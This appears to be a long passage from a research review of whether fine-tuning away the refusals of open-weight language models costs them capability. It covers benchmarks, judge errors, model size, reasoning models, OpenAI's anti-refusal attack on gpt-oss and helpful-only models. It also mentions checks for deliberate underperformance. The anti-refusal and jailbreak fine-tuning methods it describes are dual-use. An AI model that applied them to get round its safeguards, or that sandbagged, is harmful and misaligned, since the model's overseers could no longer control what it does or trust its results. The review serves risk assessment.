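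The 79 to 89 percent agreement would be the same whether instruction following fell badly in none or all of the other 20 pairings, in which MMLU-Pro held up. Those are the pairings that matter for TamperBench's main results, because the utility bound would exclude the models that the agreement comes from.

Other figures in the study suggest that scores on different tests do not always change together. Changes in MMLU-Pro had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.69 with changes on five other tests of ability, including mathematics, conversation and coding. Even the highest correlation leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained. IFEval and MT-Bench, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.92. Both may depend on what a model learned from instruction tuning, which MMLU-Pro measures less well.

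WMDP scores moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro scores but by smaller amounts, and Hossain and colleagues call WMDP a weak measure of general ability on its own. That weakness matters for the Safety Gap Toolkit results, where WMDP scores hardly moved while judged answer quality fell. LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. This may be because small models already do too poorly on LAB-Bench to lose much, but someone worried about biological weapons still can't treat a steady MMLU-Pro score as evidence about those skills. Hossain and colleagues advise combining several tests.

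In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained versions of the same 27-billion-parameter model to assert a single false claim each. One version was trained to say that Britain had voted to stay in the European Union, and another that Germany's parliament had rejected a law on cannabis. For each, they trained a control on the true outcome, using the same questions. MMLU scores stayed within about 1 point of the original model's. On IFEval, the models trained on false claims scored about 5 to 8 points lower than the controls, which themselves scored lower than the original model.

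The models' training was not meant to remove safety behavior, and their StrongREJECT scores stayed close to zero. The evidence is also thin, because there were only two claims and one training run for each version, and sampling error on the 541 prompts could be as much as 6 points either way in an unpaired comparison. Still, the TamperBench figure can't rule out this pattern, and MMLU scored by letter probabilities did not show it.

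### When compliance is mismeasured

A damaged model can look like one whose safety training was successfully removed, because Llama Guard can wrongly mark one-letter and one-word replies as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested their models on 1,840 harmful requests. One model answered a request for help hiding evidence of a murder with the word "FALSE", and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe.

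Such errors can dominate the results. Among the 8-billion-weight Qwen models trained on the science questions with one-letter answers, the most accurate had 36 percent of its replies marked unsafe, up from 7 percent before training. After training on other harmless subjects, the share was between 6 and 7 percent. Inspection of the outputs suggested that incoherent replies and unreliable judgements caused such swings. For the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the share marked unsafe generally rose as the text became less coherent.

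Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case the older GPT-2. High values are a useful warning because they often indicate incoherent text. But perplexity is a poor test of quality, since a model that keeps repeating one phrase can produce text with very low perplexity.

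Results also depend on which requests and which judge a team uses. After training on school maths, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of requests and more on another. For the smallest Llama model, the harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard fell during training, while compliance measured by a second judge rose. Hossain and colleagues scored their stripped versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two automatic judges, both built on the StrongREJECT instructions. The average score was 0.85 with one judge and 0.76 with the other, although both ranked the models' harmfulness in largely the same order.

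Even an accurate compliance score measures ability only coarsely. In TamperBench, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT after malicious fine-tuning, and the base version with 8 billion weights averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, so the small difference came mostly from the quality of their answers. Among the 8-billion-weight models, marks for specificity and convincingness averaged between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell a good answer from a very good one. A model could therefore lose a fair amount of ability with little change in its StrongREJECT score.

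### Different results from the same training

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues asked how much a safety score varies when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on two harmless datasets of 14,624 examples each and repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests.

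In the most extreme case, one model answered 73 percent of the requests after training with one random seed and 82 percent with another, so a team that ran the experiment once could have reported either figure. Scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before. For the Llama models, choosing the next word more randomly raised the average rate of harmful answers, but the effect was small enough that the choice of seed could hide it.

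Fraser and colleagues also show why counting compliant answers isn't enough. They asked two models for insults to use against a relative. Both answers counted as compliance, but one was a mild remark about the economy and the other was a list of abuse. The first model didn't refuse, but it failed to do what was asked. The researchers recommend repeating runs and grading how harmful each compliant answer is.

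The study didn't measure ability, so how much ability scores vary between seeds remains unknown. If the standard deviation were 2 points, a 3-point loss in a single run would mean little. Averaging five runs would reduce the uncertainty from seed variation to 0.9 points, enough to take the same loss seriously. Many reported changes after safety removal are smaller than 3 points and come from a single run.

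### "No better test has found a large loss"

People who think that removing safety training does almost no damage to a model can accept that benchmarks have all of these faults and still ask for evidence of damage. Critics have shown that benchmarks *could* miss it, but they have not yet produced a carefully fine-tuned model without safety training that keeps its benchmark scores and does badly on a better test.

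This reply is a strong argument against the idea that stripped models are seriously damaged. Even imprecise benchmarks would show a collapse. If a model that scored 45 percent lost a third of its correct answers, its score would fall by 15 points, about five standard errors even without comparing results question by question. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers each from eight models before and after LoRA tampering, and found 12 incoherent answers before and 1 after. Fine-tuning was also among the least damaging attacks in *The Jailbreak Tax*, which checked written answers against a key.

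The reply is much weaker as an argument that the loss is close to zero. Failing to find a loss is evidence against one only if the test could have detected it, and few people have run such tests. The published evidence that the carefully selected versions in TamperBench kept their abilities comes from MMLU-Pro. The fall in judged answer quality in the Safety Gap Toolkit is the closest thing to a counterexample, and nobody has shown that it was only a change of style. Nearly all the results so far are compatible with a loss of 5 or 10 percent in following instructions or doing multi-step work.

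A loss of that size has little effect on a developer's decision about whether to release a model's weights, so the reply is almost good enough for that purpose. But people who want to know what fine-tuning does to a model, or who have to rely on a fine-tuned model's answers, still lack a measurement.

### What an adequate test would contain

A good experiment would compare the original model, a stripped version and a control. The control would have the same amount of training, with the same settings and examples of similar length and style, but its examples would leave the refusals in place. Any loss the control shares with the stripped model comes from fine-tuning in general, so the stripped model's further loss is a better estimate of the effect of removing refusals. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used controls of this kind in their work on false claims.

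The versions being compared, all stripped of their safety training, should comply equally often according to more than one judge. People should read a sample of the answers so that one-letter replies don't count as compliance.

To measure ability, researchers should put the same multiple-choice questions to each model twice, once scored by the probability it gives each answer letter and once as a request for a written answer, checked against a key. If only the written score falls after fine-tuning, the model probably still has the knowledge but expresses it less well. Researchers should also test instruction following, multi-step maths and programming, using tasks whose results a program can check. A judge model's ratings are also useful if people have checked that high ratings don't just reflect a familiar style.

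The team should report how many answers are newly wrong and newly right. Before the experiment, it should also decide what size of loss is too small to matter, because that determines how many questions it needs. Suppose 12 percent of answers switch between right and wrong, and the team wants to rule out a loss of 2 points. It needs about 1,900 questions to have an 80 percent chance of doing so when there is no real loss, with a 5 percent risk of wrongly dismissing a 2-point loss. With 560 questions, the smallest loss it could rule out on the same terms is about 3.6 points. The team should also repeat every training run with several seeds.

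Finally, the test itself needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two ways to do this. One is to compare two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The other is to include a case with a known effect, which the test should detect. Here that could be a model deliberately damaged by a small amount. A report of "no loss" would then be informative, because readers would know what size of loss the test can detect.

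Hossain and colleagues could do some of this work without new experiments. They already have scores on several tests of ability for their 48 pairings. For the 20 pairings where the MMLU-Pro score held steady, they could report how often the other scores fell.

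## Whether larger models lose less

Many of the losses measured so far were in models with 8 billion weights or fewer, but the models that cause the most concern are far larger. If larger models lose less, those results overstate how much the damage from removing safety training protects against misuse.

People often confuse two claims about model size. The first is that larger models lose a smaller share of their ability after the same removal training. The second is that larger models can do more harm once their safety training is removed, because they were more capable to begin with. The second can be true even if the first is false. Suppose removal lowers every model's score by 20 percent. A small model falls from 60 to 48 and a large one from 90 to 72. Both lose the same share, and the large model loses more points, but it is still much more capable.

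### Answer quality from 1 to 405 billion weights

The best evidence on whether larger models lose less comes from the trivia ratings that Dombrowski and colleagues collected, which generally fell less in the larger Llama models. The table gives the relative loss in rating for the Llama models and five Qwen-2.5 models. It also gives the share of dangerous biology questions that each model answered before and after harmful training, and the learning rate of that training as a multiple of the rate for the largest Llama model.

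| Model | Loss after 51 harmful examples | Loss after 1,000 harmless examples | Dangerous questions answered | Learning rate, harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28% | 9% | 2 → 58% | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 15% | 3 → 70% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 13% | 0 → 73% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 8% | 39 → 81% | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 7% | 18 → 78% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 5% | 8% | 3 → 80% | 1 |
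| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 17% | 74 → 51% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21% | 18% | 75 → 79% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 17% | 43 → 98% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7% | 12% | 20 → 95% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8% | 13% | 21 → 92% | 10 |

After harmful training, the smallest Llama model lost 28 percent of its rating (22 points) and the largest lost 5 percent (5 points). The 17-point difference between those falls is probably real, because its sampling error would be about 14 points even if every answer got either full marks or none. The losses don't shrink steadily with size, since the 8-billion-weight model lost more than the 3-billion-weight one. After training on 1,000 harmless examples, there is no trend with size in the Llama family, and the smallest and largest models lost almost the same share of their ratings.

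Among the Qwen models, the loss seems to drop abruptly with size and then level off. The two smallest models lost about a fifth of their rating after harmful training, while the 7-billion-weight model lost 5 percent. The larger models lost slightly more, 7 and 8 percent, but differences that small are well within sampling error.

The smallest Qwen models also had few refusals to lose, since they answered about three-quarters of the dangerous questions before any fine-tuning. Harmful training lowered the share that the 0.5-billion-weight model answered to 51 percent. Yet the small models' ratings fell by as much as those of some Llama models that had refused nearly everything. Losing refusals can't explain that drop, so fine-tuning itself seems to do more damage to very small models.

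All the models in each column trained on the same number of examples, but they did not become equally compliant. The 51 harmful examples brought the largest Llama model to 80 percent compliance but the smallest to only 58 percent. Matching them would require training the smallest model further, which would probably lower its rating further too, so in this respect the comparison, if anything, understates the small model's loss.

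### What else changed with size

The different learning rates in the table are a bigger problem for the claim that larger models lose less. The three smallest Llama models trained at the same rate for a similar number of steps, and their losses of 28, 17 and 25 percent show no clear trend with size. Losses were smaller only in the larger models, which trained at lower rates.

The 8-billion-weight model, for example, trained at five times the learning rate of the largest model, which took two and a half times as many steps. Under the simple quadratic account of forgetting, those settings alone would make the smaller model forget 4 to 10 times as much as the largest. Its rating fell by 23 points, 4 to 5 times as much as the largest model's. The account is crude and assumes that models of different sizes respond alike to the same change, but it shows that the Llama trend could appear even if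 size made no difference.

The Qwen results allow a better comparison because the 7-, 32- and 72-billion-weight models were trained at the same learning rate for nearly the same number of steps. All three ended with compliance above 90 percent, and the tenfold increase in size did not reduce the loss. But the 7-billion-weight model was trained at five times the learning rate of the 1.5-billion-weight one, for about a third as many steps. Under the quadratic account, the larger model should have forgotten more, yet its rating fell by 5 points while the smaller model's fell by 18. This is the strongest sign in the data that size itself helps, at least up to about 7 billion weights.

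The cause of the smaller loss may not matter to someone who only wants to know how much an attacker would lose. Attackers can choose a suitable learning rate for each model, as Dombrowski and colleagues did, and if larger models work well with gentler training, attackers who use them will lose less. But the smaller loss would then come from the gentler training, so an attacker who trained a large model harshly shouldn't expect it.

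The models also differ in generation. The two smallest Llama models belong to version 3.2, and one of the 70-billion-weight models belongs to version 3.3. Among the version 3.1 models alone, larger models had smaller drops in ratings (23, 11 and 5 points, from smallest to largest), but the learning rate also decreased with size, so size may not explain the trend.

The largest model needed a different set-up as well. It was too big for the team's hardware at full precision, so they trained it with its weights quantised to 8 bits. They also let LoRA change more kinds of weight matrix than in the other models. Changing more matrices might increase forgetting, and the lower precision might increase or reduce it. Only Llama-3.3-70B had a similar learning rate and number of steps. Its rating fell by 13 points, compared with 5 for the largest model. That difference favours the larger model but is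 within sampling error.

At a fixed rank, LoRA also trains fewer parameters relative to a model's size as the model grows. Doubling the width and height of a weight matrix gives it four times as many weights, but LoRA trains only twice as many parameters. The team used the same rank for every model size, so it trained more parameters in the larger models. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that forgetting under LoRA follows a power law in the number of parameters trained and the number of steps, so this difference could also affect how much each model forgets.

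Trivia is easy for large models. Before harmful training, those with 7 billion weights or more scored between 93 and 97 out of 100, so they may lose some ability and still answer well. The result also depends on how the loss is measured. Harmful training lowered the largest Llama model's score from 97 to 92 and the smallest model's from 80 to 58. The smallest model lost more points, but the largest model's shortfall from full marks grew by a larger factor, to 2.7 times its original size compared with 2.1 times for the smallest. A proper test of whether larger models lose less would need questions about as hard for the large model as trivia is for the small one.

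### Knowing more to begin with

The claim about danger has much firmer support, which comes from the combined score that Dombrowski and colleagues use, accuracy times compliance rate.

To see the effect of knowledge alone, suppose the smallest and largest Llama models both comply with 95 percent of dangerous requests, the upper figure in the paper's summary of the Llama results. With the paper's rounded accuracies for biology, the scores are:

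smallest: 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52

largest: 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81

The measured compliance rates after harmful fine-tuning were lower and unequal, at 0.58 for the smallest model and 0.80 for the largest. Multiplying the fraction of knowledge questions each model answers correctly by its compliance rate gives scores of 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The largest model scores about twice as high because it answers 1.5 times as many questions correctly and complies 1.4 times as often. The original versions score only 0.01 and 0.03, so testing them would hardly distinguish the two models.

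The score also overstates the ability of weak models. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random but never refused would get 0.25. If the scores were adjusted for chance, the two stripped models would get about 0.25 and 0.64, a larger difference than before.

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a stripped model answers harmful requests as accurately as harmless multiple-choice questions, which is false if the hidden-cost view is right. But the ranking of large and small models would stay the same even if that assumption were badly wrong. The largest model's 0.68 would fall to the smallest model's 0.33 only if the largest lost more than half of its accuracy on harmful requests while the smallest lost none. The largest model's trivia rating fell by only 5 percent, and it would still score higher if its accuracy on harmful requests fell several times as much.

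The same pattern appears in Qwen-2.5. Harmful fine-tuning raised the 72-billion-weight model's score from 0.18 to 0.77. The 0.5-billion-weight model's score fell from 0.38 to 0.23 because the training made it both less accurate and less compliant. The team notes that two families are a small sample, but the pattern should hold in others because larger models generally know more, and removing their refusals leaves most of that knowledge in place.

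### Larger models in TamperBench

In preliminary experiments, Hossain and colleagues removed the safety training from two larger models by fine-tuning them with LoRA on harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. When they added jailbreak wording to the fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen3-8B (0.88 compared with 0.89).

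These scores show that safety training is no harder to remove from larger models. They are much weaker evidence about lost ability, because the score combines how often a model answers with how good its answers are. If the smaller Llama model refused 10 percent of requests and earned 0.92 on the rest, it would score 0.83. A larger model whose answers were no better would score 0.92 if it never refused. And if the larger model's answers were better, they may already have been better before the fine-tuning.

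A high score rules out some kinds of damage, such as a collapse into incoherent text. To average 0.93, a model has to answer at least 93 percent of the requests, and its answers must average at least 0.93 for specificity and convincingness. But the judge doesn't check facts, and the original model refuses too often to provide a score for comparison. Hossain and colleagues don't report the change in MMLU-Pro, the natural measure of the loss, for either of the larger models.

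Small models scored lower mostly because they gave worse answers, rather than because they refused more often. Their lower scores support the claim about danger, but don't show that small models lost more from fine-tuning, since their answers would probably have been worse before it too.

### Size and forgetting in general

General research on forgetting has looked at model size for longer, and in one early study the larger models lost more. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models from the BLOOMZ family on five writing tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and composing headlines. The relative loss on MMLU, averaged over the five stages, rose with size from 9.5 percent in the model with 1.1 billion weights to 18.4 percent in the one with 7.1 billion. They suggest that this happened because the larger models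 had started from higher scores.

Correcting for guessing makes that explanation much stronger. The smallest model scored 27.2 percent on MMLU before training, only about 2 points above chance, and lost that whole margin when it fell to 23.8 percent. The largest model fell from 33.1 to 25.6 percent, losing more than 90 percent of its score above chance, so both ended up close to guessing. On reading comprehension, which also has four options per question, the smallest model lost 81 percent of its score above chance and the largest lost 66 percent, so the correction reverses the trend.

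Smaller models' low starting scores don't explain every case in which larger models lost more. In the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, training on 1,000 harmless examples lowered the two largest Qwen models' scores on questions testing computer security knowledge by 8 or 9 points. The 7-billion-weight model, trained at the same rate for the same number of steps, lost only 1 point from a starting score of 53 percent, well above chance.

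More recent studies mostly find that size helps, but not everywhere. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion weights and then used full fine-tuning on text from twelve domains. They measured forgetting by how much worse the models became at predicting their pretraining text. Without any pretraining text mixed into the new data, their formula is:

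loss after = loss before + A × D^β / N^α + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and the other letters are constants the team fitted for each domain. The exponent α ranged from 0.32 to 0.81, so making the model ten times as large cuts the middle term to between 15 and 48 percent of its former size. Using ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies the term by between 1.3 and 3. The researchers suggest that a small model has to divide its capacity between the old task and the new one, while a larger model has room for both.

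The formula gives a plausible reason why very small models would lose the most, but applying it to a model hundreds of times larger than any in the study is risky. The constant E doesn't shrink as models grow, so the predicted forgetting never reaches zero. Bethune and colleagues also measured how well models predict ordinary text, whereas models stripped of their safety training have mostly become worse at written answers and multi-step work.

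Every model in the study was pretrained on 100 tokens per weight. That ratio can vary enormously among commercial and freely downloadable models. If a developer trains two models on the same trillion tokens, the one with 1 billion weights gets 1,000 tokens per weight and the one with 100 billion gets 10. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. A small model's greater loss could therefore come partly from its longer pretraining relative to its size.

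Other results depend on the task. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), larger models consistently kept more of their ability to translate between languages absent from the fine-tuning data, and Qwen2.5-7B forgot much less than Qwen2.5-0.5B. *CapTrack* (2026) tested a wider range of abilities and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most of them. The clearest exception was citation handling, which declined by a larger percentage in smaller models. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models lost less when prompts, rather than fine-tuning, got them past their refusals.

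These results make it likely that models with about 1 billion weights or fewer lose more than models with 7 billion, at least in writing quality. The evidence that even larger models lose less still is weak. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning still made a 14-billion-weight Qwen model forget catastrophically under some settings, while other settings produced similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Most of the loss was in tasks that required the model to write something, such as code or answers to maths problems.

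Only one direct measurement exists for models with hundreds of billions of weights. In the 405-billion-weight Llama model, trivia ratings fell by 5 to 8 percent, depending on the training data. Some smaller models lost a quarter, but that gives a developer about to release a much larger model no reason to expect that an attacker's version would lose as much.

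## Reasoning models and long tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from chat models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches and checks its work. Developers also run such models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line and may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. Serious misuse would often need such sustained work. Removing safety training might hurt performance on long tasks more than on short answers, because fine-tuning can suppress the reasoning and because small errors add up over many steps.

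### Losing the habit of reasoning

Fine-tuning on short answers can make a chat model stop early, and it could make a reasoning model skip its chain of thought. The fine-tuned model would then comply with every request and keep its knowledge, but it would solve fewer hard problems because it no longer worked through them.

The loss in performance would depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, at each setting for how much it reasons. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the model gets 92.5 percent at the highest setting and 50.4 percent at the lowest. On MMLU it gets 90.0 and 85.9 percent. If fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning as much as switching from the highest setting to the lowest, it could lose about 42 points on AIME but only about 4 on MMLU.

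One experiment shows that fine-tuning can sharply reduce a reasoning model's accuracy, although it added refusals instead of removing them. *RAJ-PGA* (2025) reports that after a 32-billion-weight reasoning model learned to refuse harmful requests from examples of direct refusals, its accuracy on ARC, a set of harmless science questions, fell from over 95 to about 60 percent. Since each question has four options, the model lost about half of its score above chance. The paper's own way of teaching refusals largely preserved accuracy, so the damage came from the form of the training rather than from learning to refuse. The score doesn't show whether the model stopped reasoning or began refusing harmless questions, and only a loss of reasoning would be a concern when safety training is removed.

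### Small losses over many steps

The earlier example of a 50-step task assumes that any mistake ruins the task, so a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The table extends the example to tasks of other lengths.

| Steps | Success at 99 percent per step | Success at 98 percent per step | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 10% |
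| 50 | 61% | 36% | 40% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 87% |

Doubling a model's error rate per step from 1 to 2 percent halves the length of task it can finish 50 percent of the time, from about 69 steps to 34. But on a test of 560 one-step questions, that change would be only about 1.4 times its standard error, so a team could easily dismiss it as noise.

The formula underestimates how often models that correct their own mistakes complete tasks. If the model corrects 80 percent of its errors, its uncorrected error rate is 0.2 percent per step before fine-tuning and 0.4 percent after, so it completes 90 percent of the 50-step tasks before and 82 percent after. But fine-tuning might also make the model worse at checking its work. If it corrected only 60 percent of its errors after fine-tuning, it would complete 67 percent of the tasks. Reasoning models do much of their checking in the chain of thought,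 so for them, worse checking could matter more than the extra mistakes.

A user who can recognise success can try again after a failure. With two independent attempts, the model that succeeds 36 percent of the time will succeed at least once about 60 percent of the time, which roughly matches a single attempt by the original model. On the 200-step task, matching the original would take about eight attempts. In practice the user would need more, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons.

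All these error rates are invented. The removal studies don't report how often a model without its safety training makes a mistake at each step of a long task. The calculation therefore shows how a small loss could become a large one, but it isn't evidence that this happens.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but not build a comparable one from scratch. They used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and always tested it at its highest reasoning setting.

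The attack began with anti-refusal training, which used reinforcement learning to make the model comply with unsafe requests. Domain training then aimed to make it as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, with the help of tools. Only the model that had anti-refusal training alone can show how much capability is lost when safety training is removed, because the skills added by domain training could hide a loss.

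Anti-refusal training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. Wallace and colleagues report that the model can keep its capabilities on hard benchmarks such as GPQA, and that the training largely preserves its reasoning. GPQA is a better check here than MMLU. When FitzGerald and colleagues used ablation to remove refusals from a military model, it lost more than a quarter of its score on GPQA's hardest questions, so the benchmark can detect damage.

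However, the paper's text doesn't give GPQA scores from before and after the anti-refusal training, so it isn't clear how small a loss the team would have noticed. The team also had to adjust the training settings to preserve the model's capabilities, which suggests that other settings would have done more damage. That fits the view that the loss of capability comes from how the training is done.

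### Biology: mostly willingness and browsing

Four of the biology tests were OpenAI's own. Most of their questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and the released model rarely refuses them. It does refuse a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, so it scored about zero on those. The biology-trained version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20 percent, but much of that increase came from its willingness to answer rather than from new ability.

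The table compares the biology-trained version with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 1 point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
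| Long-form threat questions | worse | no clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | worse | clearly better |

The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much. In the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on that test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the difference at 1.2 points in o3's favour. On procedures containing errors, the biology-trained model remained below the human expert baseline even after training aimed at that skill.

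SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the biology-trained version did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment also included long design questions and tasks for agents, and according to OpenAI, it found the model below o3 in overall reliability and depth. This comparison of two separate models doesn't directly measure the effect of removing safety training, but similar scores on sets of questions don't guarantee similar performance on longer work.

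Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology-trained version's improvement to anti-refusal training and web browsing. They compared it with other open-weight models available in mid-2025 but did not attack those models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them. Losing its refusals made the model much more useful on questions it had refused, and the team reported no loss of general ability large enough to cancel that gain.

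### Cybersecurity: nothing to unlock

The released gpt-oss model never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores. Some of the tests were competition puzzles in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program. Training on easier puzzles raised its score on the professional ones slightly, but the gain was within what chance could explain. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The other methods the team tried added at most 4 points.

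The longest tests used five simulated computer networks, where the model had to chain many actions together to complete an operation. No model completed any of these operations without hints. The tests can't show whether removing safety training makes models worse at long cybersecurity tasks, because a model's score can't fall if it already fails every task.

Wallace and colleagues found that most of the models' failures had little to do with security. The models wasted time on slow commands, misread the output of their tools, made too little use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon. The calculation with a fixed error rate per step doesn't account for these failures of planning and persistence. A stripped model could manage its time worse than the original even if it made no more errors per step.

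The team also estimated that reaching a 75 percent success rate on the professional puzzles would take about 367 attempts per puzzle. They consider that many attempts feasible for someone searching published source code for flaws, but think it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Retrying can therefore make up for lost reliability much better in some kinds of misuse than in others.

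### The best-resourced attacker

OpenAI worked under conditions that few attackers could match. It had its own training system and people who knew the model. It also had good reason to avoid damaging the model, because a weakened model would have made the release look safer than it was. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation organisation METR, made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11.

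OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that someone with enough skill and money can remove a large reasoning model's refusals while keeping its scores on hard short tests, but it is poor evidence about typical attempts. Most of the losses described earlier, including the lower trivia ratings that Dombrowski and colleagues found, came from supervised fine-tuning on other people's answers. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which may be why the model tends to forget less. Someone who fine-tunes a reasoning model on short written examples has no reason to expect the same result as OpenAI.

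The worst case still matters most when deciding whether to release weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers should assess an open-weight model by the capability a well-resourced person could extract through fine-tuning. Developers can assess a closed model as they run it, with refusals and monitoring in place.

### What helpful-only models add

Comparing scores for a developer's helpful-only and released versions of a model on the same harmless tasks could show whether the model loses any ability when experts remove its refusals. But system cards, the documents developers publish with new models, mostly use helpful-only versions to estimate the most a model could do in dangerous fields.

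For the Claude Opus 5 *System Card* (2026), Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of the model from different points in training and on a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test. On virology questions with images, for instance, the best version scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.22. Reporting the maximum is sensible for estimating risk, but it can't show whether the helpful-only version did better or worse than the released one.

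When Anthropic reports a helpful-only result separately, the released model's refusals prevent a comparison. In a test of running an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed to run one on its own, while the released model refused the tasks. The helpful-only version of a later model, Mythos 5.1, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk from manipulation. The company called that result inconclusive because the test appears too easy for current models and uses simulated people as targets.

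In its biology comparison, OpenAI used the helpful-only o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from o3 by evading its safeguards. In cybersecurity it used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 percent of the time. These choices suggest that OpenAI doesn't expect a helpful-only model to be much weaker than the released one, but they don't measure the difference. None of these results establishes whether helpful-only models are weaker than the public versions, equally capable or stronger.

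A helpful-only model may also fail to show its full ability. Without checks, a low score could reflect reluctance that survived the removal of refusals rather than a loss of ability. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of one such check. Another Claude model searched 1,000 records from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

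### Long tasks before and after removal

The most promising comparison on long tasks also comes from gpt-oss. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI gave both the released version and the anti-refusal version five tests of software engineering and AI research, including SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes reported faults in real software, and PaperBench, in which it tries to reproduce published AI research from scratch. These tasks take many steps and give a model no reason to refuse, so a difference in scores would directly measure how much capability the anti-refusal training removed.

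In discussing the results, OpenAI compares gpt-oss with its closed models but doesn't say whether the anti-refusal version did worse than the released one. All the models performed similarly on SWE-bench Verified, and gpt-oss scored 2 points below the closed model o4-mini at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's own staff. As of October 2026, no published study seems to report a stripped open-weight reasoning model's scores on long tasks alongside those of the original. The maths losses that Xie and colleagues found after training on ten examples were on short problems, so the finding can't be extended to tasks with hundreds of steps without further evidence.

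A small experiment in the Opus 5 system card shows that a model can score well on short tests and still do poorly on a long task. Opus 5 had matched or slightly beaten another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, on automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 a harmless research project. Each had 24 hours to plan and run a campaign to design 30 proteins that attach to one protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Opus 5 delivered nothing in one of its two attempts, and in the other it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs.

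The experiment had only three runs, and neither model had lost its refusals, so it can't show how much capability a model loses when its refusals are removed. Opus 5 failed because it kept rechecking its work and ran out of time to produce designs. If fine-tuning made a model spend more or less of its time checking its work, the model could fail a day-long task even if its answers on short tests stayed the same.

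## Defences meant to make removal costly

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't monitor how people use the model or filter what they ask, so any protection has to be in the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that there are many ways to compromise such a model and few to defend it. Several teams have tried to build stronger protection because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. Some train models so that harmful fine-tuning fails, and others train them so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model.

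A defence can reduce a model's ability before anyone attacks it, which affects every user, or only when someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples, which affects the attacker.

### Self-destructing models

The idea of a model that resists harmful adaptation in this way goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model that works normally for its intended purpose but gives no head start to someone adapting it to a harmful one. They defined the head start as

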